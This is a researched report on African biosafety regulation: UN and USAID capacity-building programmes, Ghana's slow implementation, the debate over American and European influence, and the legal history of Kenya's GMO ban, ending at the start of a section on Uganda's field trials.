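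Institutional delays and political turnover held Ghana back more than a lack of money did. *Implementation of the National Biosafety Framework for Ghana* (Risoli, 2018) found that the country had spent only 56% of its $636,364 grant by October 2017, three months after the project closed. That is less than $6,000 for each month the project ran, close to what the drafting countries had managed on. Ghana passed its law in 2011 but did not set up the National Biosafety Authority until 2015, so for most of the project there was no agency to train or equip. Governments and ministers changed, and officials had to explain biosafety to each new set of politicians. In late 2017 the authority had 10 of its 25 planned staff, nearly all on loan from other institutions, and it lacked computers and an internet connection. Laboratory equipment that the project had bought in 2015 was still in its packaging.

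Risoli compared Ghana's project with those in Liberia and Nigeria, which ran over much the same years. The table adds Namibia, using Norgbey and Gbedemah's findings, and shows where each country stood soon after its grant ended in 2017.

| | Namibia | Ghana | Nigeria | Liberia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety law | 2006 | 2011 | 2015 | Drafted, not passed |
| Regulations under the law | 2016 | Drafted, not approved | 2017 | Drafted, not approved |
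| Responsible office | Small unit in the national budget | 10 of 25 planned staff | Agency with 207 staff | Unit within the environment agency |
| Laboratory | Equipment bought, not yet in use | Equipment still packed | Fairly operational | In place, not operational |

Ghana, Liberia and Nigeria make a useful comparison because all three ratified the Protocol in 2003 and drafted their frameworks with the same UN help. Fourteen years later, Nigeria had a large agency, Ghana had a small and incomplete one, and Liberia was still waiting for its parliament to act. Liberia was by far the poorest, with an income per head of about $455 in 2016, against $1,513 in Ghana and $2,178 in Nigeria. But income does not explain why Nigeria had twenty times as many biosafety staff as Ghana, since its income per head was only somewhat higher. The two governments had chosen different models. Nigeria gave one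 agency all the functions, while Ghana's authority was to be a small secretariat that relied on seven existing regulators, such as the food and drugs authority and the plant protection service. Ghana's office therefore needed fewer people than Nigeria's, but it still had less than half the staff it had planned for.

The evaluators rated the projects in Ghana and Namibia satisfactory. They based these ratings on whether each project delivered its own planned outputs, such as written guidelines or trained officers, and allowed for obstacles outside its control. A project can therefore be rated satisfactory even if the country still has no regulator able to test a shipment.

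### Ratifications, laws and regulators

The great majority of African states have joined the Protocol, but far fewer have passed biosafety laws. A 2018 paper counted only 12 countries with such a law, and a later presentation by a Ugandan council counted 23, which is still less than half of Africa's 54 states. The difference may reflect new laws, different definitions of a biosafety law, or both. Laws often passed long after drafting had ended. Ghana passed its act seven years after its 2004 draft, and Nigeria passed its act nine years after its 2006 framework.

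The first argument for the programme is that it sped up ratification of the Protocol. The GEF Evaluation Office concluded that the projects did this by making officials and politicians aware of the treaty. By the time of the 2006 evaluation, 125 countries had ratified it, including 31 of the 38 that had finished their frameworks. Countries still drafting had been slower to ratify. The effect is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it, because a government keen on the treaty would probably also have finished its draft sooner. Ratification also gave countries duties that many could not yet carry out.

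There is better evidence that the programme left a usable base. Ghana's 2011 act began as the draft law in its 2004 framework, and its new authority later revised and adopted guidelines from the same document. In some other countries, the coordinating committee became the permanent national biosafety committee. Before its parliament passed the act, Ghana also issued regulations for laboratories and field trials in 2007 under an existing law on scientific research. Its biosafety committee used them to authorise five field trials in 2012 and 2013. The committee could not approve general planting under these regulations, but officials and scientists gained experience with them while the act and the new authority were delayed.

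The case against the programme is that it produced documents more than regulators. In 2006 the evaluators warned that if countries adopted their drafts without more technical help, the worst result would be "paper compliance", meaning a law that exists but that hardly anyone applies. The criticism is largely fair for countries with little experience. Their drafts called for committees they could not staff, and a few days of training could not fill the gap. It is less fair to blame UNEP when a draft did not become law or an office received no budget, because parliaments and cabinets made those decisions.

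The GEF could have spent the $33.9 million it allocated to drafting in 130 countries on about 55 of the larger grants instead, but some 75 countries would then have received nothing. The larger grants did not guarantee a regulator, as Ghana's unspent money shows. Staff, a budget and a legal mandate all had to be in place at the same time, and a project lasting three or four years could easily fall outside the period when they were.

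Norgbey and Gbedemah suggested that countries pass their biosafety law before such a project begins, as Namibia had done, and that the project last 60 months. Ghana's experience shows that a law alone is not enough. Its parliament had passed the act before the project started in May 2012, but the grant ran for about three years before there was an authority to use it. The advice would also steer money towards countries that had already passed a law. Liberia would not have qualified, and its officials would have had even less help persuading parliament to act.

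## The US biosafety programme and the dispute over donor influence

The United States never joined the Cartagena Protocol, but for about twenty years it paid to help other countries write and apply the laws the treaty called for. In May 2003 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) started the Program for Biosafety Systems (PBS) and chose the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), a research organisation in Washington, to run it. PBS worked in about ten countries at a time, in Africa and Asia, and stayed in some for a decade or more, whereas the UN programme had spread its money over 130 countries.

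The programme's main award had reached $25.8 million by September 2013, and USAID's country offices had added $4.2 million in separate awards, according to the USAID-commissioned *Performance Evaluation of the Program for Biosafety Systems* (Potter 2014). HigherGov, a database of US government awards, lists another $14.8 million for 2013 to 2019. Uganda's separate award provided about $23,700 a month for eight and a half years, more than four times the monthly value of an average GEF drafting grant.

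### Drafting, training and outreach

Each country had a local coordinator, usually with a background in science or agriculture, who dealt with the ministries day to day. When officials had to write a law or rules, the coordinator could call in consultants, most of them based in the United States. The programme's plan included legal training, retreats for small drafting teams and lessons in defending regulatory decisions against challenges.

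PBS also tried to reach people who could influence the regulators. Staff took politicians to see field trials at home and commercial plantings abroad, on the principle that "seeing is believing". In Malawi they worked with an association of agricultural journalists. In Uganda and Indonesia they helped coalitions of scientists, officials and industry groups organise and speak publicly about biotechnology.

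PBS combined these methods in Malawi. Parliament had passed a biosafety act in 2002, but the government had not put it into practice. PBS gave money and technical help for the regulations and guidelines, and trained the inspectors and the national biosafety committee. Bunda College then planted insect-resistant cotton at three sites with money from Monsanto, the American company that had developed the cotton. The committee approved the second season's trial with much less difficulty than the first. PBS had built its training around a real application, whereas many officials in the UN programme never had one to work on. The drawback was that the regulators learned their work from an adviser and an applicant who both hoped the crop would succeed.

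The African results IFPRI listed in 2013 included a contribution to Kenya's biosafety law and regulations, guidelines that led to eight field trials in Uganda, and Malawi's first trial. By 2017 it had added Nigeria's 2015 law, which it said PBS had helped to "catalyze". PBS later helped Ethiopia, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria write guidelines on gene editing, according to *Technical assistance from the PIM-supported Program for Biosafety Systems* (2021), by the CGIAR Research Program on Policies, Institutions, and Markets. Gene editing changes an organism's DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species.

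### What USAID's evaluation found

USAID planned for two evaluators, but the specialist in evaluation methods left after the first country visit. Robert Potter, an expert in biotechnology regulation, finished the evaluation alone. He read the programme's documents, visited Indonesia, Uganda and Malawi, and drew on interviews with more than 60 people. USAID or the programme's own staff had recommended most of the beneficiaries he met, and he warned that they could be expected to speak well of the programme. His list of interviewees includes two Monsanto employees and two people from CropLife, which represents pesticide and seed companies, but nobody from a group that campaigned against modified crops. He also had no comparison with countries that PBS had not helped.

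Potter found that PBS had been effective up to confined field trials. All three countries could receive an application for a trial, review it, approve it and inspect the site, and he gave PBS considerable credit for that. None of them had a system that could take a crop through to commercial planting. He attributed this to politics. Ministers could easily allow trials as long as foreign funders paid for them and few people objected, whereas commercial planting needed new laws and a public budget and could provoke opposition. Some biosafety committees had no government budget. Potter concluded that many governments did the minimum the treaty required, and only when outsiders paid.

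The mandate of Indonesia's presidentially appointed biosafety commission ran out in mid-2013, and the government did not appoint a new commission. The technical committees kept assessing products, but nobody could approve them, which delayed approval of a drought-tolerant sugar cane. PBS replied that elections delay such appointments in many countries, including the United States, and that a vacancy did not prove the system weak. That is a fair point about a delay of a few months, but Potter's broader worry was that the commission had no firm legal basis to protect it from politics.

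The programme mainly reported to Washington how many people it had trained and how many policies, regulations or procedures had reached each of five stages. Potter thought neither figure measured whether a regulator worked, and suggested measuring how long an application took at each step. PBS accepted that its measures were inadequate. The ratings of the GEF's projects had the same weakness.

Potter also saw PBS facing a choice between technical advice and advocacy. If it gave only technical advice, it would keep its reputation as an "honest broker" but miss USAID's larger aim of getting new crops to farmers. If it became an advocate, it would need different staff and more money for public relations, and might end up funding posts inside government agencies. He expected it to settle somewhere in between, and warned that the two roles could conflict.

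### The charge of American influence

Critics thought PBS had been an advocate from the start. Haidee Swanby, who worked at the African Centre for Biosafety in Johannesburg (now the African Centre for Biodiversity), made their case most fully in *Who benefits from GM crops?* (2015), written for Friends of the Earth International. She argued that the Cartagena Protocol obliged African governments to regulate before they had the experts to do it, and that the United States stepped in with a different agenda.

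In Swanby's account, an earlier USAID project, based at Michigan State University from 1991, taught African scientists to develop modified crops, and some of them later advised their governments. PBS then worked on the laws. When national laws came slowly, USAID turned to regional trade blocs, whose officials cared more about trade than about the environment. She wrote that the two projects had "effectively infiltrated African policy space" and described the overall change as "from precaution to promotion". She judged precaution by the African Union's model law, which a Union committee adopted in revised form in 2014.

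USAID's own documents support much of what she said about motive. The terms of reference for Potter's evaluation describe the aim as laws "which facilitate development and adoption of biotech crops". The intended outcomes include commercial release and the ability to "counter pressures from anti-GM lobbies", and outreach is meant to prevent "backpedaling to more precautionary policies". According to IFPRI, the programme's director, Judy Chambers, had been USAID's senior biotechnology adviser and then handled international government affairs for a private biotechnology company. Her career helps explain why critics doubted that the programme was impartial, though it does not show that she gave bad advice.

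It is much harder to show that PBS changed the content of the laws, because public records are clearer about who paid than about who wrote which clause. In several countries, American and UN money also funded work on the same legislation.

| | Help from the UN programme | US awards for PBS work there, to 2013 | Biosafety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | Draft law in its 2004 framework | $1.0 million, 2005–08 and 2012–13 | 2011 |
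| Kenya | Larger grant to apply its framework | $1.1 million, 2007–13 | 2009 |
| Nigeria | Framework finished in 2006 | $0.55 million, 2007–13 | 2015 |
| Uganda | Larger grant to apply its framework | $2.4 million, 2004–13 | None in force |

In Ghana, the first American award came after the UN-backed draft but before the act based on it. PBS could have altered the draft during that time, but the dates alone cannot show that it did.

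The clauses that survived show little obvious American influence. Kenya and Nigeria both define modified organisms much as the Protocol does, and Nigeria's 270-day limit for a decision matches the Protocol's. Kenya has regulations on labelling, which the African model law also requires. This is hard to reconcile with Swanby's expectation that American-trained officials would write "an absolute minimum of regulation". She was more cautious about whether the laws complied with the Protocol, saying that many "may contravene" it.

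American help also did not lead quickly to approvals. In 2015 Swanby counted four African countries that had approved a modified crop for cultivation: South Africa, Burkina Faso, Egypt and Sudan. None was among the seven African countries where PBS was working in 2013. Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria have approved crops since then, so the programme may have had a slower effect. There is good evidence that USAID wanted to promote these crops and that PBS shaped the procedures for field trials, but only weak evidence that PBS removed precaution from national law.

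### The charge of European influence

Robert Paarlberg, who had traced some of Zambia's fears to its vegetable exporters, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Africa adopted Europe's excessive caution. *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* (Ongu, Olayide and colleagues, 2023) lists five channels through which he says this happened. European governments gave more aid than the United States did, and had considerable influence over the UN drafting programme. Most of the groups campaigning against biotechnology were centred in Europe. Africa exported six times as much farm produce to Europe as to the United States, and its political elites had closer cultural ties to the former colonial powers.

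The evidence for the trade channel is strong. Kenya's regulator refused to allow the release of a modified gypsophila, a cut flower, although the applicants had met every biosafety requirement. Its chairman said in 2022 that it refused for fear of losing the European flower market. No European government had to ask for the refusal, which may well have been sensible for Kenya's growers but was not based on the flower's safety.

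Paarlberg's claim about the UN programme is weaker. The GEF's evaluators found that the agencies running it had favoured neither side. The GEF commissioned the evaluation, so it was not fully independent, but the evaluators criticised the programme freely on other matters, which gives their finding some weight. A neutral programme could still have slowed approvals by accident, through draft laws that were too demanding for poor countries to apply. African governments also had cautious views of their own, as their draft treaty and their model law show.

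European money did reach the campaigners. Swanby's report thanks the Dutch foreign ministry and Brot für die Welt, a German church charity, for their funding. Paarlberg's argument also had an American sponsor. He contributed a chapter to *Genetically Modified Crops in Africa* (Falck-Zepeda, Gruère and Sithole-Niang, 2013), which came out of a conference supported by USAID. PBS helped to pay for the book, and the book's lead editor headed PBS's policy research. This funding is a reason to check both sides' arguments carefully, but it does not show that either is wrong.

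To test the idea that Europe had influenced African biosafety rules, Ongu and colleagues compared the rules in Kenya, Nigeria and Uganda with those in Sweden. They read laws and official guidelines and interviewed researchers in all four countries and regulators in the three African ones. The African laws referred to the Cartagena Protocol and did not copy European directives, which define a modified organism more broadly. Officials have up to 150 days to decide on a field trial in Kenya, 270 days in Nigeria and 90 working days in Uganda, compared with about 120 days in Sweden. Ongu and colleagues heard of no major obstacles to field trials in the African countries, but they did find delays when developers wanted to move on to general planting.

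This is evidence against the claim that African parliaments simply copied European law. It is weaker evidence about informed caution, fear of lost exports or pressure from campaigners, which leave few traces in a statute. Sweden is also one of the European Union's most permissive members, with 146 approved trials between 1991 and 2021, so it does not represent European caution well. The lead author worked at the Science Foundation for Livelihoods and Development in Kampala, which appears to be one of the collaborators Potter interviewed about PBS.

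Ongu and colleagues rely heavily on gene-editing rules as a sign that African states no longer followed Europe. Kenya and Nigeria treat edited crops much like conventional ones if the final product contains no foreign genes, whereas the European Union at that time regulated all edited crops as modified organisms. But PBS had helped both countries with their guidelines, which makes these rules some of the best evidence for American influence. Each government could also have preferred the lighter approach for its own reasons.

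### Requests from governments

Programme staff denied that they had pushed anyone. IFPRI described PBS as working "at the request of countries", and USAID made a similar point about its later biotechnology grants, which Agrilinks' *Grant Opportunity* says were for partners "that choose to apply these technologies". In their reply to Potter, PBS staff distinguished helping to establish sound regulation from advocating for the technology, and said that public relations was not their job. The coalitions they worked with were mostly "self-assembled".

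Malawi's case partly supports this account. Its parliament had passed the act before PBS began, and the environment ministry enthusiastically backed the field trials. The agriculture ministry showed little interest, however, so a request from one part of a government did not mean that the whole government agreed. PBS also chose countries partly by their political climate, and it entered Malawi because it judged the situation there favourable to biotechnology. Requests from countries selected in this way are weak evidence of what African governments in general wanted.

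PBS staff also did more than wait for requests. According to the description of the third award, PBS would "identify, initiate, and facilitate" reforms, and the programme's plan lists advocacy of biotechnology among its outputs. Potter worried that if PBS became too close to its partner coalitions, people would see the coalitions as a proxy for the US government. The claim that PBS responded to requests is probably true of much of the technical work, such as writing procedures for a trial that scientists already wanted to run, but it is less convincing for the campaigns to get bills through parliament.

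### The African Union's network for regulators

African governments had reason to want biosafety advice that did not come from the United States or the European Union. In 2007 a high-level African panel on biotechnology recommended a continental effort, and the next year the continent's science ministers approved the African Biosafety Network of Expertise (ABNE). The African Union's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, describes it as an "Africa-based, Africa-led initiative". ABNE offers training and scientific information to national biosafety committees, research institutes' own committees, plant quarantine officers and policymakers. A small regulator that cannot employ its own specialists can consult the network's.

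ABNE's money came mainly from the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. The foundation's *NEPAD-Michigan State University Partnership to Bolster Africa’s Biosafety Capacity* (2008) announced a first grant of $1.5 million. A five-year grant of $10.4 million followed, according to Laursen in *African GM safety drill*. In 2012 the foundation added almost $1.5 million, partly so that ABNE could hire more staff and match the African Union's pay, Africa Guardian reported. The network was based in Ouagadougou, but Michigan State University, which had housed USAID's earlier crop project, helped train its staff.

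ABNE moved the advisers to Africa but did not give them an African source of income. It was not neutral about the technology either, since its stated goal includes enabling countries to "harness" biotechnology while limiting the risks. Nordling reported that Bill Gates, at the ceremony for the main grant, complained that an "ideological wedge" endangered the African debate. Swanby counted his foundation among those trying to force genetically modified crops on unwilling countries. The African Union was in effect supporting both its own strict model law and a network meant to help regulators make use of the crops. Regulators could draw on both, but only the network had paid staff to explain its approach.

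### After USAID closed

In January 2025 President Trump stopped nearly all of USAID's work abroad, and he later dismantled the agency, according to Grist. By March 2025 the government had cancelled about 83% of USAID's programmes, farmdoc daily (2026) reported. Nearly all of the agency's 17 farm research laboratories at American universities received notices that their funding would end.

PBS had depended on USAID since 2003. From 2020 it led a grant on policy for crops made with new breeding methods, and it was still leading a USAID grant in 2023, according to Iowa State University Seed Science Center's *SSC to launch training program on life cycle of biotech-derived seeds*. It is unclear whether that grant had ended before the freeze. Either way, PBS had lost the donor that paid for nearly all its known work.

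The effect on a related project is better documented. In 2020, USAID awarded $8 million for work on virus-resistant cassava to a partnership that included regulatory experts and breeders in Kenya, Uganda, Nigeria and Rwanda. The partners had spent $6.75 million when the funding stopped on 25 February 2025, according to the Danforth Center's *The Impact of Policy Shifts on Farmers and Global Food Security*. Regulators need years of trial data to judge a crop, and a project that loses its funding may never produce that data.

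ABNE was less exposed to a decision in Washington because its main known donor was the Gates Foundation, but this left it dependent on one private foundation in Seattle. The foundation made ABNE another grant in April 2020, according to Gates Foundation's *African Union Development Agency* (2020).

American aid had been unreliable well before 2025. Ethiopian researchers won $13 million in 2021 to develop a potato resistant to late blight, a destructive disease. They lost the money when the United States suspended non-humanitarian aid to their country, as Genetic Literacy Project's *USAID’s funding freeze on blight-resistant GM potato research in Ethiopia* (2024) reported. Late payments also left PBS six to nine months to do a year's work. It kept some money in reserve to cover the gaps, and USAID then criticised it for underspending.

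Some of what the programme built does not need further aid. The laws and field-trial procedures remain in place, and by 2013 Ugandan scientists PBS had helped train were teaching courses in neighbouring countries. Elsewhere in agricultural research, Devex reported that scientists had set up a platform after the closure so that scattered experts could keep applying for projects together. But skilled people move to other work if nobody pays them to review applications, and those who remain need money for inspections and laboratory tests. Namibia's biosafety unit was more secure than the committees Potter had described because it had a place in the national budget and they did not.

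## Kenya's biosafety law and its ban on modified crops

By 2012 Kenya, with help from the UN and US biosafety programmes, had most of the regulatory system they were trying to create. Parliament had passed the Biosafety Act in 2009, and the National Biosafety Authority started work the next year. By November 2012 the authority had written four sets of regulations, covering laboratory work, environmental release, trade and labelling. That month the Cabinet bypassed the Act and banned modified food. The dispute over the ban was still unresolved in 2026, when drought destroyed much of the maize crop.

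Under the Act, nobody may import a modified organism or release it into the environment without the authority's written approval. The authority assesses the risks of each application, invites public comment and consults other agencies. An applicant who wants to plant the crop then needs a licence from the environment agency, which first requires studies of the environmental and social effects. *Green crimes* (Khamala, 2022), a legal study that supports the use of modified crops, reports that Kenya approved imports of modified maize under the new system in July 2011 to relieve a food shortage.

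### The rat study and the ban of 2012

In September 2012 a French team led by Gilles-Éric Séralini published a two-year study of rats in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. The team had given the rats either a modified maize that tolerates the weedkiller Roundup or Roundup itself, and reported tumours. Critics said that the groups of rats were too small to support the conclusion and that the strain was already prone to cancer. France's biotechnology council reviewed the study at the government's request and found that it had not established a link between the maize and the tumours. The journal retracted the paper in November 2013, but another journal republished it the following year.

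Kenya's ban was a year old by the time of the retraction. On 8 November 2012 the Cabinet told the public health minister, Beth Mugo, to use public health law to prohibit imports of modified food and feed and the open cultivation of modified crops. The ban was to last until a review had examined the long-term effects on human health, according to Kenya's Court of Appeal in *Kenya Peasants League v Attorney General & 19 others* (2025). Khamala traces the decision to the rat study, and the timing supports him.

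Kenya had just set up a body to check alarming results like this one, but the Cabinet did not use the Act that governed it. A cautious government could reasonably have paused imports while specialists checked the result. Khamala adds that the national science council supplied no evidence for the ban and that the government never published the ban in the Kenya Gazette, the official record. Kenya's Environment and Land Court noted in *Law Society of Kenya v Attorney General & 3 others* (2023) that the public had no say either.

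Mugo appointed a task force under Professor Kihumbu Thairu to carry out the review. It was to evaluate the effects of modified organisms on health and the environment, Kenya's capacity to monitor them, and other countries' policies. The task force reported in 2014, and the ban remained in place for another eight years. By March 2025, the government had still not released the report. Khamala lists two of its recommendations, guidelines for safety testing and a stronger regulatory framework, but a government could follow both whether it kept or lifted the ban.

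In August 2015 the deputy president, William Ruto, told reporters that the government would soon lift the ban. A small farmers' group went to court to stop this, complaining among other things that the task force's report was secret. The government's lawyers said Ruto had expressed a personal view, and the judge declined to intervene because the government had not yet made a decision.

### Approvals during the ban

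The authority kept processing applications. In June 2015 Kenya's agricultural research organisation and the African Agricultural Technology Foundation applied to release MON 810, an insect-resistant maize usually called Bt maize. The authority advertised for comments, held a public meeting in Nairobi and at first allowed only performance trials. In 2016 Monsanto applied to run similar trials of insect-resistant cotton, which Kenya later approved for cultivation.

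In June 2021 the authority also approved open cultivation of a cassava that resists brown streak disease, after five years of confined trials. The Cabinet had banned open cultivation of any modified crop, and Khamala concluded that the authority's board had ignored the ban. *GMO Adoption in Kenya*, a review by the law firm DLA Piper Africa, lists further approved projects on drought-tolerant maize, vitamin-enriched cassava and fortified sorghum.

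These approvals are good evidence that Kenya had people who could assess a crop's risks. They also left developers with two sets of rules, so a company could satisfy the authority and still not know whether ministers would let farmers plant the crop or millers buy it.

### The reversal and the petitions

The Cabinet lifted the ban on 3 October 2022. Ruto was now president, and the Horn of Africa was in its worst drought for 40 years. The Cabinet cited the task force's recommendations, which were still not public. Nine days later the authority gave Bt maize a ten-year approval for planting, food, feed and trade.

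Opponents filed four petitions between October 2022 and January 2023. The petitioners included the lawyer Paul Mwangi, a farmers' organisation called the Kenya Peasants League, and the Law Society of Kenya. According to Down To Earth, some said the government had acted hastily, without public participation or the necessary environmental assessment. Others feared the loss of indigenous seed and the power that patents would give to seed companies.

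| Date | Court | Decision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | High Court | Extended an interim suspension until it could hear expert witnesses | Imports and planting on hold |
| 30 June 2023 | High Court | Refused to hear the Law Society's petition together with the others | Two courts considered the same Cabinet decision |
| 12 October 2023 | Environment and Land Court | Dismissed the Law Society's petition | High Court's suspension continued |
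| 7 November 2024 | High Court | Struck out the remaining petitions | Suspension ended |
| 7 March 2025 | Court of Appeal | Granted an injunction until it decides the appeal | Imports and further steps on hold again |

The case split in two because Kenya's courts have different jurisdictions. The Environment and Land Court may hear claims about the right to a clean and healthy environment, but the other petitions also invoked additional rights. Justice Thande of the High Court therefore ruled that neither court could hear all the petitions.

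Justice Angote of the Environment and Land Court decided the Law Society's petition first. He treated the Cabinet's announcement as a policy statement, not a legal instrument, and found no law requiring the Cabinet to consult the public before making such a statement. The authority did have to consult the public about Bt maize, and he found that it had. He rejected the complaint about secrecy because the Law Society had never asked for the information in writing. He also held that nobody could grow the maize without an environmental licence. He did not rule on whether the maize was safe because the petition had not asked him to.

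The Law Society's case had ended, but the High Court's suspension was still in force. Newspapers nonetheless treated the matter as over, and The Standard reported that the government was free to import modified food. The other petitioners were still waiting for a hearing, which the High Court had scheduled for December, according to Ghetto Radio. Their case had by then passed to a new judge, Justice Mugambi, who asked whether the Environment and Land Court had already settled it. A year later he decided that it had and struck out the petitions.

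The petitioners had some reason to feel cheated. One High Court judge had found their case too different from the Law Society's for the same court to hear both, but another then found the cases so similar that the judgment in the Law Society's case also settled theirs. The High Court had suspended imports so that it could hear expert witnesses, but it ended the case without hearing them.

### The injunction of March 2025

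After the suspension ended, the authority resumed public consultations on Bt maize in December 2024. In January 2025, the Kenya Peasants League asked the Court of Appeal to stop the government from acting until the court decided the League's appeal. Three judges granted most of the request on 7 March. All the parties agreed on the three-part test that Kenyan courts apply to such applications.

The League had to show that its appeal was arguable, which required only one serious point, even if the appeal was unlikely to succeed. The Court of Appeal found such a point in the conflict between the two High Court judges. The first had ruled that the petitions were different, and nobody had appealed against that ruling, so it was a fair question whether the second could later treat them as the same.

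The League also had to show that without an injunction, the harm it wanted to prevent might happen before the court ruled, making a win pointless. The judges said modified crops are extremely difficult to withdraw because they can reproduce and cross with other varieties, and noted that the government's side had not disputed this. Officials had argued that the Biosafety Act would control any risk and that nobody had challenged the Act, but the judges gave more weight to the precautionary principle.

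The third part of the test is the public interest, which Kenya's Supreme Court added in 2014. The judges acknowledged that biotechnology might help with food shortages, but thought it was worth waiting "a couple of months". They expedited the appeal, telling both sides to file their papers within weeks so that the court could hear it in its second term of 2025. The injunction stops officials from taking further action to allow imports of modified crops and food or to carry out the Cabinet's decision, but it does not undo what they did before it was issued.

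This test tends to favour the side that wants to keep things as they are. In 2023 the attorney general asked the same court to lift the High Court's suspension. Genetic Literacy Project reported that a different bench refused, because the government could still win its appeal and import the maize later. Waiting would delay the government, but the petitioners could suffer a permanent loss if imports went ahead. The argument that the loss would be permanent is much stronger for seed and whole grain than for flour. The injunction covers food generally, so it also blocks the milling compromise that Zimbabwe and Malawi used in 2002.

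The League is asking only for the High Court to hear its petition properly, so if it wins the appeal, the arguments about the Cabinet's decision will begin again before another judge. It is unclear whether the appeal has been heard. In June 2026, *Maize tangled in policy debates on price, GMOs* (Leny, 2026) still treated the injunction as the latest ruling in the case. The article also described a High Court judgment from November 2025, but that judgment was made under a different law and concerned farmers' right to save and share indigenous seed.

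### The drought of 2026

In June and July 2026, parts of western Kenya had some of their lowest rainfall since 1980. In the US Department of Agriculture report *Dry Weather Decimates Kenyan Harvest*, Gitonga and Kimitei (2026) cut their forecast for the maize crop from 4.5 million tonnes to 2.2 million. They expected Kenya to need a record 2.3 million tonnes of imports in the year to June 2027, about four times as much as the year before. Sihlobo (2026), in *Drought-hit Kenya should lift ban on GMO maize imports*, put the need at about two million tonnes. On 11 August the agriculture minister had announced imports of only one million bags, or 90,000 tonnes (Capital FM, *Govt to Import One Million Bags of Maize Amid Expected Deficit*, 2026). The plan later grew to 25 million bags, about 2.3 million tonnes, according to Beja in *Government to import 25 million bags of maize*.

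Kenyans mostly eat white maize, which few countries export in quantity. South Africa is one of them, and Gitonga and Kimitei expected it to export 2.5 million tonnes of white and yellow maize. But about 80% of its maize crop is genetically modified, according to Freight News' *Lifting ban on GM maize imports prudent for Kenya*. Sihlobo, who is South Africa's presidential envoy on agriculture and the chief economist of its farm business chamber, urged Kenya to lift the restriction. His roles give him an interest in those exports, but the American figures support his point about supply.

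Nearby countries might just be able to supply the maize Kenya needs. Tanzania, Uganda and Zambia grow unmodified white maize, and the American forecast put their combined exports at 1.6 million tonnes, about 0.7 million less than Kenya requires. Zambia, which refused modified maize in 2002, had a record harvest and a surplus of perhaps 1.47 million tonnes. That could make up the shortfall, but Zambia may keep some because forecasters expect bad weather next season. *Ruto turns to neighbours for maize to stave off shortages* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that in late November Ruto was seeking import deals with three countries in the region to avoid a shortage as early as February 2027.

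The restriction on modified food is making the shortage harder to manage, but it did not cause it. Bt maize resists insects, not drought, so planting it would probably have done little to save the crop. Kenya also charges a 50% tariff on maize from the United States, Brazil and Argentina, most of which is yellow. By August a 90-kilogram bag cost about 4,500 shillings, compared with a peak of 6,000 in 2022. The restriction may do more harm in early 2027 if the regional deals fall short.

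### Which part of governance capacity failed

A shortage of regulators does not explain what happened in Kenya, because the authority assessed crops, consulted the public and approved some applications. It was still enforcing the Act in July 2026, when its acting head told customs and plant health officers to hold modified imports until the authority had cleared them (allAfrica, *NBA Tightens GMO Import Rules, Requires Mandatory Clearance*, 2026). The Environment and Land Court called the country's legal framework robust, but its judgment is weaker evidence of how good the risk assessments were, because the court did not examine the science.

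Kenya lacked agreement on who had the final say over modified crops. The Act gave the authority power to decide each application, but the Cabinet decided on all of them at once when it imposed the ban and again when it lifted it. If Justice Angote was right that the 2022 announcement was only a statement of policy, the 2012 one may have had no more legal force, and the authority could have approved crops throughout. The ban worked because officials and importers mostly obeyed it. Once the Cabinet had made the issue political, a sound risk assessment of one maize variety could not settle it.

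Keeping the task force's report secret made this worse. Supporters of the ban could not see whether the task force had answered their fears about health, and supporters of the reversal could not use its findings to defend the decision. Publishing the report would have cost almost nothing. The authority had consulted the public about one type of modified maize, but the Cabinet consulted nobody about the general policy, where participation mattered most, in 2012 or, as far as the court records show, in 2022. DLA Piper Africa found that public trust in modified crops remained very low.

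A government that followed the Act might still have faced lawsuits, since the Law Society also challenged the authority's approval of Bt maize. But a published report and a decision made under the Act would have given judges something more definite to review. The UN and US programmes trained regulators and helped to write laws, but they could not make a Cabinet use either. Ministers could also ignore a well-staffed AI regulator if they were free to ban or allow a system without consulting it.

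### The case for the courts

Campaigners see the same events as a success for the courts. Greenpeace Africa called the injunction a triumph for farmers and consumers, and David Otieno of the Kenya Peasants League argued that modified crops deepen farmers' dependence and do not solve hunger (quoted in NationofChange, 2025). On this view, the Cabinet used a drought to push through a change based on a secret report, and the courts stopped it from doing something Kenya might never have been able to reverse. The Cabinet's announcement declared modified white maize "now authorized" before the authority had approved any for general planting.

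This is a good defence of the first suspension. In December 2022 the High Court was reviewing a hurried decision and planned to hear experts, and a few months' delay would have done little harm compared with a mistake that spread from field to field. Critics of modified crops also had reason to doubt that Kenya needed them urgently. Leny reports their argument that the country's yields are low mainly because of poor soils and too little fertiliser, which new seed would not fix.

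The defence has weakened as the delay has grown. No court has heard evidence on whether the maize is safe, so the courts have protected Kenyans from a hasty approval without helping them reach an informed decision. Between November 2012 and August 2026, imports of modified food were free of both the ban and court orders for a total of little more than six months. The Court of Appeal expected its pause to last a couple of months. Seventeen months later, Gitonga and Kimitei still listed South African maize as largely unavailable to Kenya.

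## Uganda's field trials without a biosafety law

Uganda has never had a biosafety law, whereas Kenya had one that its Cabinet bypassed. Ugandan scientists have run field trials of genetically modified bananas, cassava and other crops since 2006, and officials have assessed and inspected the trials. Farmers still cannot plant any of these crops. Parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and a revised one in 2018, but President Yoweri Museveni refused to sign either.

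### The science council's committee

Uganda started building its biosafety system because of medical and veterinary research. In the early 1990s, Makerere University asked the Uganda National Council for Science and Technology for permission to test a genetically engineered growth hormone on cattle, but the council never approved the test. *Readiness for Environmental Release of Genetically Engineered (GE) Plants in Uganda* (Zawedde, Kwehangana and Oloka, 2018) attributes this to limited biosafety capacity. A later review, *Uganda's evolving national biosafety system* (Zawedde, Kwehangana and colleagues, 2025), says that a trade dispute between the United States and the European Union interrupted the assessment.

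In 1995 researchers proposed Africa's first trial of a preventive HIV vaccine, which contained a modified canarypox virus. The council then wrote biosafety guidelines and in 1996 set up the National Biosafety Committee, which approved the trial that year. The committee gives the council technical advice, and by 2018 its members included experts in human and animal health, biodiversity, insects, law, trade and consumer rights. Research institutes have their own committees, which check experiments first and recommend field trials to the national committee. The American programme PBS and the African Union's network ABNE helped train inspectors. More than 1,000 Ugandan scientists, regulators and policymakers have had some biosafety training through foreign and regional partnerships.

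### The trials and their legal basis

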